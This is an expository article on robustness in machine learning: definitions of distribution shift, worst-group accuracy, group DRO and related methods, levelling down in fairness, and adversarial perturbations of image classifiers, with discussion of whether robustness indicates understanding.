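# Robustness of machine learning models: what it means and whether it shows understanding

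## What it means for a model to be robust

A machine learning model is robust if it keeps performing well when its inputs differ from the data it learned from. This matters outside the laboratory, where a program that reads X-rays will eventually get images from a new scanner, and one that recognizes road signs will have to do so in snow. Some researchers also treat robustness as a clue to what a model has learned. In *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wrote that it indicates "a deeper, more meaningful understanding of the task at hand", beyond recognizing surface patterns. How good that inference is depends on the meanings of "robust" and "understanding", and researchers use both words in several ways.

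### Training, testing and use

Much of the research on robustness concerns supervised learning. Developers collect examples, each of which pairs an input with the correct answer, or label: a chest X-ray, say, with a radiologist's verdict on whether it shows pneumonia. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, that turns an input into a prediction. A loss function scores how far each prediction falls from the label, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters to bring down the average loss over the *n* training examples:

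$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(h_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its label and $L$ is the loss.

A low average loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a model will do well on new ones, because a large model can memorize the examples it was trained on. So developers set some examples aside before training, usually by a random split. They use one portion, the validation set, to choose among models and settings, and save another, the test set, for a final check.

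Using the test score to predict performance on future cases relies on the assumption that the training examples, test examples and future cases are all drawn independently from the same source, the training distribution, with the same frequencies. Statisticians call this assumption i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed). If it holds, a large test set gives a good estimate of the future error rate. Splitting the data at random makes the test set resemble the training set, but next year's patients, or another hospital's, may still differ from both.

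A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the inputs a model receives later. Sometimes the training data were collected in a way that favored some kinds of case over others. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, use the engineers' term "train-serving skew" for models that do well in development and badly in deployment. Sometimes the world changes. For example, a dry cough and a lost sense of smell were clearer signs of COVID-19 in 2020 than two years later. People may also change their behavior in response to the model, as loan applicants do when they work out what raises their score.

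Many different rules may also fit the training data equally well, and better sampling from the same source doesn't solve this problem. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a method for training several models that perform about equally on data from the training distribution but differently on data from elsewhere. These models get about the same score on an ordinary test, even though one of them may rely on a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the training distribution but isn't the rule the developers wanted.

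Some of the clearest measurements of the gap come from radiology. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review from 2025, found lower performance on outside data in all six studies it compared, but the size of the drop varied widely. In one study, specificity, the share of healthy patients the model correctly cleared, fell from 94% to 70% when researchers tried the model on older trauma patients. In another, accuracy across different hospitals fell only from 92.3% to 91.1%, which the review attributes to training on good data from several centers.

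### Three kinds of change

Adhikarla and colleagues say a robust model's performance should stay steady when the mix of subpopulations shifts, when inputs vary slightly, and when inputs are unlike the training data. They cite *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), but the three shifts defined in that paper are spurious correlations, rare attribute values and unseen attribute values. Small perturbations, which aren't among them, are studied in a separate line of research and work differently.

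Subpopulation shift is a change in proportions. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, treat all data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, regions or demographic groups. Each domain $d$ has its own distribution $P_d$, and the training distribution is a weighted sum of them:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_{d} q_d^{\text{train}} P_d$$

In a subpopulation shift, the $P_d$ stay the same and the weights $q_d$ change. Every group in the new data also appeared in training, though perhaps rarely. Adhikarla and colleagues give the example of a dog-or-cat classifier trained mostly on Labradors and beagles, then applied mostly to Chihuahuas. Since nobody knows the future weights, researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies,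 so it can't fall below worst-group accuracy, however the weights change.

A perturbation changes a single input. An image $x$ becomes $\hat{x} = x + \delta$, where $\delta$ is small enough that the correct answer stays the same. Researchers measure the size of the change as a distance between the two images, for instance the largest change to any one pixel. Text has no such obvious distance, so they use typos, synonyms or whole rewordings that keep the meaning. In both cases, they then check whether the model's answer changes, either on average over random perturbations or under the most damaging one an attacker can find (an adversarial example).

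Unseen inputs contain something that was absent from training. In Koh and colleagues' terms, the test domains and the training domains don't overlap. Wiles and colleagues define the shift by attributes, where some value $v$ of an attribute $a$ has $p_{\text{train}}(a=v)=0$ but $p_{\text{test}}(a=v)>0$. In their running example, a model learns to name shapes from red and blue ones and is then tested on green ones. They require at least two colors in training because the model can learn that color is irrelevant only if color varies. Neither definition measures *how* unlike the training data an input is. The usual score compares average accuracy on the new domains with accuracy on the old ones.

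The kinds of shift sometimes overlap. Wiles and colleagues treat an unseen value as the limiting case of a rare one, with a frequency of zero. One of the WILDS datasets, of satellite images, combines two kinds of shift. Its test images come from later years than the training images, so the period is new, but they cover the same regions, and the aim is to do well on every region.

### Freiesleben and Grote's definition

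The philosophers Timo Freiesleben and Thomas Grote proposed a definition that covers all of these changes and a good many others. Ben Braiek and Khomh base their own on it. Its starting point is that "robust", like "taller", is incomplete on its own. In ordinary speech a coffee machine can simply be robust, but a claim that someone could check has to specify four things:

1. The *target* is what must stay stable. Usually this is accuracy in deployment. It can also be the model's individual predictions, or the explanations that other software produces for them.
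2. The *modifier* is what changes. Most often this is the distribution of inputs, though it can be the training data or a setting of the training algorithm. It has to come before the target in the chain from data collection to use, since otherwise changing it could have no effect.
3. The *domain* is the set of changes to the modifier that count.
4. The *tolerance* is how far the target may move.

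The target is robust to the modifier if no change in the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. In symbols, with target $T$, modifier $M$, domain $\mathcal{D}_M$, tolerance $\alpha_T$ and a distance $d$:

$$\text{for all } m \in \mathcal{D}_M:\quad d\big(T,\; T_{\mid do(M)=m}\big) \le \alpha_T$$

The expression $do(M)=m$ comes from the theory of causation and means that someone sets the modifier to $m$. Freiesleben and Grote therefore regard robustness as a causal notion. It concerns what would happen to the target if someone changed the modifier, whether or not anyone does.

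Suppose a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays gets 92% of cases right at its home hospital. The target is accuracy, the modifier is the source of the images, and the tolerance is 3 percentage points. The model scores 90% on images from new scanners and 84% at another hospital. It is robust to the new scanners, because a loss of 2 points is within the tolerance, but not to the change of hospital, where it loses 8 points. If the domain includes both changes, the model isn't robust, because the definition requires the loss to stay within the tolerance for every change in the domain. With a tolerance of 10 points, the model would be robust to both changes.

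Whether a model is robust doesn't depend on how often each change occurs. In the same invented example, suppose 95% of future images come from the new scanners and 5% from the other hospital. Average accuracy would be 89.7%, only 2.3 points lower, but the model isn't robust over the domain that includes both. Freiesleben and Grote use this feature to distinguish robustness from estimates of uncertainty, which weight scenarios by how likely they are.

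Chest X-ray models differ in how much performance they lose on images from new sources. *NeuroPlast*, a 2026 paper on medical image classification, reports a model trained on children's X-rays from Guangzhou that scored 97.9% within that collection but 79.5% on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. On the new images it still caught 99.4% of pneumonia cases (its sensitivity), but it correctly cleared only 59.4% of healthy lungs (its specificity). Whether it counts as robust therefore depends heavily on which measure has to hold up. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, also from 2026, reports much smaller losses. It tested five model configurations trained on one large collection, and on two other collections they lost between 0.9 and 2.7 points of AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. All five would meet a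 standard that allowed a 3-point drop.

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, but Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Vagueness* that it sets no metrics or thresholds for this. They recommend specifying "robustness of what" and "robustness to what" separately for each use. A filter that selects safe videos for children should maintain its precision even if it blocks some harmless ones, while the owner of a shoplifting detector may accept false alarms.

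### Robustness, generalization and accuracy

A model generalizes, in the standard sense, if it performs well on new examples from the training distribution. Freiesleben and Grote argue that generalization is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, since it gives assurance only about an environment that doesn't change. It is necessary because a model that performs poorly on the training distribution has no performance worth preserving.

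Many researchers now speak of "out-of-distribution generalization", which brings generalization closer to robustness. Freiesleben and Grote still distinguish the two, because the newer phrase does not specify which distributions a model should generalize to or how large a drop in performance is acceptable, and because it applies only to performance, whereas explanations can also be robust. Their objection is fair when the phrase is used loosely. It is weaker when an author specifies the shifts and the acceptable drop, because the two terms then mean nearly the same thing for accuracy.

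Definitions disagree more sharply on whether robustness requires accuracy. *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness* (Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen, 2021) postulates that the two are independent, so by its definition a classifier that gives the same answer to every input is maximally robust. The paper also proves a lower bound on accuracy under perturbation. If a model has accuracy $\alpha$, perturbations change the correct answer in at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of cases, and the model's own answer changes in a fraction $\delta$, then its accuracy on the perturbed inputs is at least $\alpha - \epsilon - \delta$. With invented values of 92%, 1% and 3%, that accuracy is at least 88%.

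Adhikarla and colleagues also call robustness "orthogonal to performance" and accept that a model that scores poorly everywhere can be robust. This is hard to reconcile with their claim, in the same section of the survey, that robustness indicates understanding. A classifier that answers "healthy" to every X-ray is perfectly steady but understands nothing. Robustness could indicate understanding only if "robust" means accurate as well as steady.

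Some evidence suggests that language models are more consistent on tasks they perform well. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 100 questions from each of six datasets, with 24 versions of each question that kept its meaning but changed details such as wording or added stray characters. They counted a model as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer to all 24. Performance on a dataset accounted for 92.4% of the variance in this measure. On film reviews, where the models scored 95–97%, they were fully consistent on 81–94% of items, compared with the 33–54% expected if errors had fallen at random. The paper concludes that robustness mostly comes with mastery of a task and is seldom a separate trait of the model. Its data include exceptions, such as two models that scored one point apart on a set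 of yes-or-no questions but had consistency of 78% and 56%. The study tested only light changes of presentation, so it doesn't show what happens with a new population or a new kind of question.

### The limits of robustness, and of the word

No model is robust to everything, so a claim of robustness is either false or incomplete unless it states a domain. Freiesleben and Grote give two reasons. First, if no change to the modifier could affect the target, the modifier wouldn't be a cause of it, and robustness would be trivial. Second, for any model there are deployment distributions on which its performance drops, which they infer from the "no free lunch" theorems of learning theory. For example, if a hospital used the invented model only on cases like the 8% of home-hospital X-rays it gets wrong, its accuracy would be close to zero.

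Some researchers doubt that "robustness" refers to one thing. In *A.I. Robustness*, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) reviewed 380 papers, called the notion "ill-defined" and found that different subfields use it in different ways. A skeptic can go further and call it a loose label for problems with nothing in common, and experiments give this view some support. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that image classifiers trained on particular artificial corruptions mostly became robust only to those corruptions. Wiles and colleagues compared 19 methods across more than 85,000 trained models and found that the best method varied with the dataset and the shift. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, concludes that gains under one kind of shift don't reliably carry over to others. *From Approximation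 to Emergence* (2026) states that out-of-distribution generalization "is not one problem", because each theorem depends on an assumption about the kind of shift.

Freiesleben and Grote accept that people want robustness for different purposes, but they argue that the problems share a structure. Every kind of robustness has a target, a modifier, a domain and a tolerance. They are right that the problems have a common form, but problems with a common form can have quite different causes, and the inference from robustness to understanding depends on the causes. If a model withstands image noise for one reason and a change of hospital for another, its success with noise is weak evidence that it has what it needs to handle a change of hospital.

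### Three readings of "understanding a task"

On a behavioral reading, understanding a task means passing every test that understanding would be enough to pass. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) describe a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on tests from other instructors. The tutor had concluded that the student grasped arithmetic, and now suspects cheating or memorized answers. Likewise, a model that has a capacity should perform robustly on any task for which that capacity is enough. Grzankowski and colleagues add that one failure only lowers confidence that the model has the capacity, since the failure may have another explanation.

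On a causal reading, understanding a task means having a causal model of what produces the data. Such a model describes which variables influence which and can predict the effects of intervening on them. Suppose pneumonia clouds the lungs in an X-ray, and the hospital with the sickest patients has a scanner that leaves a mark in the corner of each image. Both the clouding and the mark predict pneumonia, but only a causal model separates them correctly. It predicts that curing the patient would clear the lungs but leave the mark, and that erasing the mark would not help the patient.

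A mechanistic reading involves looking inside the model for machinery that computes the task's rule. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three levels of understanding by how a model organizes its internal computation. At the highest level, which the paper calls principled understanding, the model no longer relies on memorized facts but uses a compact "circuit" that connects them. For example, one system might store all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, while another might add digit by digit and carry. Their answers within that range would be identical, so telling them apart would require inspecting their workings or testing them on larger numbers.

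A single system can also be robust under one reading and not under another. A pocket calculator satisfies the mechanistic reading for addition without having a causal model of anything. A diagnostic model might have the causes of pneumonia right and still fail a behavioral test because it can't process images at the resolution used.

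## Equal performance across subpopulations

On one view, a model is robust if it works about equally well for every subpopulation, so the key metric is worst-group accuracy. The argument for this view is that average accuracy can hide a failure on a small group until that group becomes more common.

Suppose a model that reads X-rays is right in 98% of cases for adults, who make up 95% of a hospital's patients, and in 60% of cases for children, who make up the other 5%. Its average accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%. If the same model reads the same kinds of X-rays at a hospital where half the patients are children, its average falls to 79%. The accuracy that matters for a child is 60% at both hospitals.

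TabPFN, a real model that makes predictions from tables of data, shows the same pattern. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) reports a simulation in which two large groups supplied 90% of the training data. TabPFN's accuracy averaged about 66% over four groups but was only about 31% on the worst of them.

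### How a change of mix changes the average

The risk of group $g$ is the model's expected loss on cases from that group's distribution, $P_g$:

$$R_g = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[L(h_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the risk is the error rate, and worst-group accuracy is 1 minus the largest $R_g$. The average risk weights each group's risk by its share of the cases, $q_g$, so subtracting the old average from the new one gives

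$$R^{\text{new}} - R^{\text{train}} = \sum_g \big(q_g^{\text{new}} - q_g^{\text{train}}\big) R_g$$

In the example, the children's share rises by 45 percentage points and the adults' share falls by the same amount. The error rate therefore rises by 0.45 × 40% − 0.45 × 2% = 17.1 points, and accuracy drops from 96.1% to 79%.

If every group has the same risk, the sum is zero, because the shares always add up to 1 and their changes therefore cancel out. Conversely, if the average risk stays the same for every possible mix, all the group risks must be equal. For any group $g$, one possible mix consists of $g$ alone, and its average risk is $R_g$, so every $R_g$ equals the old average.

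Kim and colleagues derive a bound on the damage from a particular change:

$$\big|R^{\text{new}} - R^{\text{train}}\big| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_g \big|q_g^{\text{new}} - q_g^{\text{train}}\big| \cdot \big(\max_g R_g - \min_g R_g\big)$$

Developers usually can't control the first factor, how far the mix of groups shifts, but they can try to narrow the second, the accuracy gap between the worst and best groups. A shift toward the better-served groups raises average accuracy even if the model hasn't improved.

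The formula covers only subpopulation shift. It gives no guarantee if the children at the new hospital have different illnesses, or if the hospital also treats a group that was absent from the training data.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Performance gaps between groups often arise because an irrelevant feature correlates with the label in most of the training data. To study this, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds, in which the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, with 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land and 184 a landbird on water. A model that used only the background would classify 95% of the training images correctly and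 misclassify the other 240.

They also used CelebA, an existing collection of celebrity photographs, with hair color as the label and gender as the irrelevant feature. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men, so the rule "men aren't blond" rarely fails in the training set.

Networks trained in the ordinary way, by minimizing average loss, reached 97.3% average test accuracy on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but only 60.0% and 41.1% on the worst group in each dataset. The same networks classified at least 99.9% of the worst group's *training* images correctly, so they had fitted the exceptions in the training data without learning much that carried over to new ones.

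Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, explain how this happens. Early in training, the background is enough to classify most images correctly and confidently. The loss on those images then drops to almost zero, which leaves little pressure to learn what the birds look like. The network overfits to the remaining exceptions instead.

Worst-group accuracy falls as the spurious correlation in the training data gets stronger. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% when the background was uninformative, 73.8% when it matched the bird in 95% of images, and 38.4% when it always matched. Kim and colleagues prove a related result for a model that minimizes the average loss over two groups,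 one in which the shortcut always works and one in which it always fails. Increasing the first group's share can never reduce the second group's disadvantage.

### Training for the worst group

If the average is the problem, an obvious remedy is to train on something else. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \hat{R}_g(\theta)$$

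Here $\hat{R}_g$ is the group's average loss on the training examples. Minimizing the worst group's loss also minimizes the loss under the worst possible mix of groups, because that mix consists of the worst group alone. Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it raises the weights of groups with high losses, then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the weighted loss. It needs a group label for every training example, but not for the cases the model is later used on.

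Group DRO at first did little for CelebA, where worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1%. A large network can fit every training image, so the worst group's training loss was already close to zero, leaving almost nothing to minimize. Penalizing large parameters or ending training early kept the network from memorizing the images. With these settings tuned, group DRO reached 91.4% on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training, and 88.9% on CelebA, compared with 47.8%. Average accuracy fell by 3.5 points on Waterbirds and 2.0 points on CelebA.

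A simpler alternative, sampling every group equally often, reached 88.0% and 83.3% accuracy on the worst group in the two image datasets. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, equal sampling scored 64.8% on the worst group, slightly below ordinary training, while group DRO scored 77.7%. Equal sampling doesn't correct for some groups being harder to fit than others.

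### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO changes how the whole network is trained, which Kirichenko and colleagues found is often unnecessary. An image classifier typically has many layers that compute features of the image and a last layer that weighs these features to choose a label. They took networks trained in the ordinary way and replaced the last layer with one fitted on a small set of images in which all groups were equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, about as high as with group DRO.

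This worked because the networks had learned features of the birds as well as the backgrounds. One network, trained without any birds on the "wrong" background, scored 38.4% on the worst group. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain gray, the same network scored 94%. It had learned features that could tell the birds apart, but the background outweighed them.

Retraining the last layer has limits. In another experiment, each image had a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, the networks hadn't learned enough about the vehicles for a new last layer to recover high accuracy. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve performance on the worst group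 but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

These results make worst-group accuracy an awkward measure of understanding. The Waterbirds networks that scored 75% and 93% computed exactly the same features. If we judge understanding by behavior, only the second network passes, but if we judge it by mechanism, the two are mostly identical.

Some kinds of equality don't require changing the model. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) studies classifiers that output a set of possible labels, and measures coverage, which is how often the set includes the correct label. With a separate threshold for each group, the worst group's coverage stayed flat as the correlation between the label and an irrelevant feature changed. The irrelevant feature was still fully recoverable from the network's internal representations, and removing it changed worst-group coverage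 by at most 0.022. Steady coverage across groups is therefore poor evidence that a model has stopped representing the irrelevant feature.

### Generative classifiers

Both remedies so far need someone to identify the groups. Li and colleagues avoid this by changing what the model learns. An ordinary classifier estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the image. A generative classifier learns $p(x \mid y)$, how likely an image is given the label, and then uses Bayes' rule to choose

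$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y\; p(x \mid y)\, p(y)$$

For images, they used a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. To classify a picture, the program adds noise to it and has the model remove the noise once for each label, then picks the label with the smallest error. This kind of model has to account for the whole image, so it must learn about the bird as well as the background.

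On Waterbirds, the generative classifier scored 79.4% on the worst group, compared with 32.2% for an ordinary classifier, and average accuracy rose from 88.8% to 96.8%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 50.5% to 69.4%, while average accuracy fell by 1.2 points. These figures are lower than those for group DRO partly because all the models were trained from scratch, whereas the earlier studies started with networks pretrained on a large set of other photographs.

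On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled toxic or not, worst-group accuracy rose from 53.3% to 61.4%, but average accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. Classifying images this way also takes an amount of computation that Li and colleagues call "impractically high".

They add that there is "no free lunch". In simulated data, the generative method did better than the ordinary one when the relevant feature predicted the label very consistently, but did worse, both on average and on the worst group, when they made that feature noisier. The generative method favors whichever feature predicts the label most consistently, which isn't always the one the developers want it to use. For example, a scanner's mark in the corner of an X-ray may predict the label more consistently than a faint clouding of the lungs.

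### Equality without quality

Equal performance across groups, like stable performance in general, is easy to achieve if accuracy doesn't matter. A program that flips a coin to choose between two labels is right about half the time in every group, so its average accuracy stays about the same when the mix of groups changes.

The usual reply is to judge a model by its accuracy on the worst group and ignore the size of the gap. The hypothetical X-ray model has a gap of 38 points between adults and children, but its worst-group accuracy of 60% still beats the coin's 50%. This is a good reply, but it replaces the claim that robustness consists in equal performance with the weaker claim that a robust model does well enough on every group.

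A second problem is that developers can close a gap by making the model worse for the group it serves best. If they degraded the X-ray model until it misread 40% of adults' images, adults and children would be equal and no child would be better off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down" and argue that many standard methods for making models fair do it. Such methods equalize some measure, such as the share of cancers the model detects, partly by worsening the model's performance for the better-served group. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that do nothing to help the other group, such as missing tumors in cancer screening that the model could have found.

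They argue that levelling down harms people arbitrarily wherever performance is valuable in itself, as in medicine. They say it also shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected and conflicts with the aims of equality law and with many theories of justice. They conclude that attempts to justify it in particular cases will rarely succeed in practice. Their alternative, which they call "levelling up", is to set a minimum acceptable rate for every group and raise any group that falls below it.

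Worst-group accuracy doesn't reward levelling down, since lowering accuracy on the best group can't increase it, but it doesn't penalize it either. A model that scores 98% and 60% on two groups has the same worst-group accuracy as one that scores 60% on both, so it makes sense to report the average as well. Improving accuracy on one group can also reduce it on another. Sagawa and colleagues found that when they gave too much extra priority to small groups, accuracy improved on those groups but fell on larger ones.

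### Who chooses the groups

Worst-group accuracy also depends on which groups are chosen, so the figure means little without a list of them. It equals average accuracy if all the cases form one group, and a single error brings it down to zero if every case is its own group. Splitting a group can lower the figure but never raise it, because the accuracy of the whole group is an average over its parts. If the X-ray model did badly on elderly women, its 98% accuracy on adults would hide this, just as the overall average hid its poor results on children.

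*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) points out that people sometimes identify the relevant groups only after a model is in use. For example, studies of heart disease long underrepresented women. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the groups that mattered to doctors changed with new variants, vaccination and earlier infections.

They also prove that group DRO can reach a solution that is worse for an omitted group than ordinary training is. For any division into two or more groups, this is true of at least one group, though not necessarily all of them, unless ordinary training was already optimal for the remaining groups. The basic reason is that ordinary training minimizes the average loss over everyone, so a model with a lower average loss on the known groups must have a higher loss on the omitted one.

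Their experiments show both outcomes. On CivilComments, they revealed one identity category at a time, such as comments that mention Muslims, and measured accuracy across all identities. Automatic Feature Reweighting, which retrains the last layer with more weight on examples with high loss, scored about 38% on the worst group, 10 points below ordinary training. Group DRO scored 63–67%, well above ordinary training.

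Group DRO may work well enough with approximate groups. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment without giving group DRO anyone's gender. Instead, they gave it a related attribute, whether the person was wearing lipstick, plus four distractions such as eyeglasses and smiling, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when group DRO had the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training with the same strong penalty on large parameters. This helps only when developers have a rough idea of what might go wrong.

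Another way to choose groups is to check which ones the model distinguishes. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) took models that were already trained and trained them further, varying each group's share of the new data from 0% to 100% while keeping the total amount fixed. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the new data included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the new data included none of them. Neither a group's rarity in the original training data nor the model's initial accuracy on it reliably predicted which groups would benefit from more data.

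The distance between the groups in the model's internal features was a better predictor. Alloula and colleagues prove part of this, showing that if two groups look nearly the same in those features for each label, retraining the last layer on a different balance of the groups can't change the accuracy on either group much. Someone deciding where to collect more data could measure this distance, but they would still need a list of candidate groups to compare.

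### Methods that need no group labels

Researchers have tried to remove the need for a list of groups, but many of their methods still use group labels on a validation set to choose settings. Accuracy can depend heavily on those labels. Just Train Twice, an older method that gives extra weight to examples a first model got wrong, has a published worst-group accuracy of 81.1% on CelebA with settings chosen this way. When Gourabathina and colleagues ran it without group labels, it scored 48.3%, below their 57.6% for ordinary training. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to labels, but its method also needs group labels in the validation data.

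Several methods from 2026 use no group labels for training or for choosing settings. One of them, MARLA, by Gourabathina and colleagues, finds the examples where an ordinary model gives the correct label a low probability. It then corrects the model's output along the few directions in its internal features where these examples vary most. MARLA raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 90.1% on Waterbirds and from 57.6% to 82.8% on CelebA, without lowering average accuracy on either.

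Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, observes that a network handles typical images with a shared rule but fits the exceptions one at a time, which makes its answers on them fragile. Applying a fixed perturbation to every training image flips the model's answer much more often on the exceptions. Giving these images more weight raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when using the true group labels.

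Raising accuracy on the worst-performing group without labels can still lower accuracy for the majority. *SAGE* (2026) reports that worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 44.6% to 85.7%, while average accuracy fell from 95.5% to 90.1%.

The approach also works beyond images. Kim and colleagues grouped training examples by how similar they looked in TabPFN's internal features, then applied group DRO to these estimated groups while adjusting only 0.016% of the model's parameters. Across five datasets, average worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 72.6%, and average accuracy over groups also rose. On income data from Massachusetts, however, worst-group accuracy fell from 77.0% to 70.9%.

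These methods reduce the need to know the groups in advance, but they can't replace missing information. MARLA, for instance, works only if the relevant failures appear in the data it learns from and the model's features already contain the information needed to correct them. Checking the results also still requires group labels. All the worst-group figures above come from tests in which researchers had decided which groups to measure.

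## Stability under small changes to the input

On another view, robustness concerns single inputs rather than groups. A model is robust in this sense if its answer stays correct when the input changes by too little to matter. Two photographs that look identical to a person show the same thing, so a model that labels one a horse and the other a ship is wrong about at least one. Worst-group accuracy can miss this failure, because a model might classify every test photograph correctly and misclassify only near copies of them.

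In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) strengthened the argument. Digital images often store each color value as one of 256 levels and discard any finer difference. They argued that if the classes are well separated, it isn't rational for a classifier to respond to changes smaller than that precision. Yet GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier at the time, classified a photograph differently after a perturbation about the size of one level. They concluded that such classifiers hadn't learned "the true underlying concepts" behind the labels, even when their test scores were good.

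### Robust error and the perturbation budget

Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, defines the robust error of a model $h$ as

$$R_{\mathcal{U}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{z\in\,\mathcal{U}(x)} \mathbf{1}[h(z)\neq y]\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{U}(x)$ is the set of allowed versions of the input $x$. The term in brackets is 1 if the model gets any of those versions wrong and 0 if it gets them all right. Suppose a model misclassifies 5 of 100 unaltered photographs, and misclassifies at least one allowed version of another 30. Its ordinary error is 5% and its robust error is 35%. If $\mathcal{U}(x)$ contains only $x$ itself, the two errors are the same.

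The definition compares each answer with the correct label, so a model can't do well by ignoring its input. A constant classifier, which Tibo and colleagues count as maximally robust, would have a robust error of 90% on a test with ten equally common classes.

The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, determines how large the set is. Most often it caps the change to any one color value:

$$\mathcal{U}(x) = \{x+\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}$$

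The usual budget is 8/255, or eight brightness levels, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 on ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes. The budget can instead cap the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, which allows a large change to a few pixels or a small change to many. The usual cap on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, or about 2.3 levels per value if the change is spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values. A larger budget can raise robust error but never lower it.

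### Why tiny changes add up

A linear classifier shows how changes that are invisible one by one can flip an answer. It multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

Suppose it answers "horse" if the score $s$ is positive and "ship" if it is negative. To push the score down as far as the budget allows, lower every input that has a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and raise every input that has a negative weight by $\epsilon$. Each change moves the score in the same direction, so the total shift is $\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. With 10,000 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and a budget of 4/255, that is

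$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{4}{255} \approx 1.57$$

Small changes to the input can switch the classification of any image from "horse" to "ship" if its score is below 1.57. If the image had ten times as many input values, with weights of the same size, the shift in the score would be ten times as large, even though no single value would change by more than before.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If each input moves up or down by 4/255 at random, the standard deviation of the shift is $0.01 \times \tfrac{4}{255} \times \sqrt{10{,}000} \approx 0.016$, a hundredth of the worst case.

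Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear overall, behave almost linearly over short distances, partly because designers choose components that make the networks easy to train. To test this, they calculated perturbations as if the networks were linear. One type of network that misclassified about 1% of ordinary handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered ones, with a perturbation budget of 0.25.

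*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) disputes the emphasis on the number of inputs. It argues that adversarial examples exist when the boundary between two answers lies close to the data, regardless of the number of dimensions, and illustrates this with a two-dimensional problem. The two accounts are compatible for the classifier above. Its weights form a vector of length 1, so an image with a score of 1.5 lies at a Euclidean distance of 1.5 from the boundary, and the perturbation, with a length of 1.57, is just long enough to cross it. Having many inputs lets tiny changes add up to a large distance, but only images within that distance of the boundary are at risk. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) adds that the perturbation must move the image across the model's boundary but not across the true one, since otherwise the new answer would be correct.

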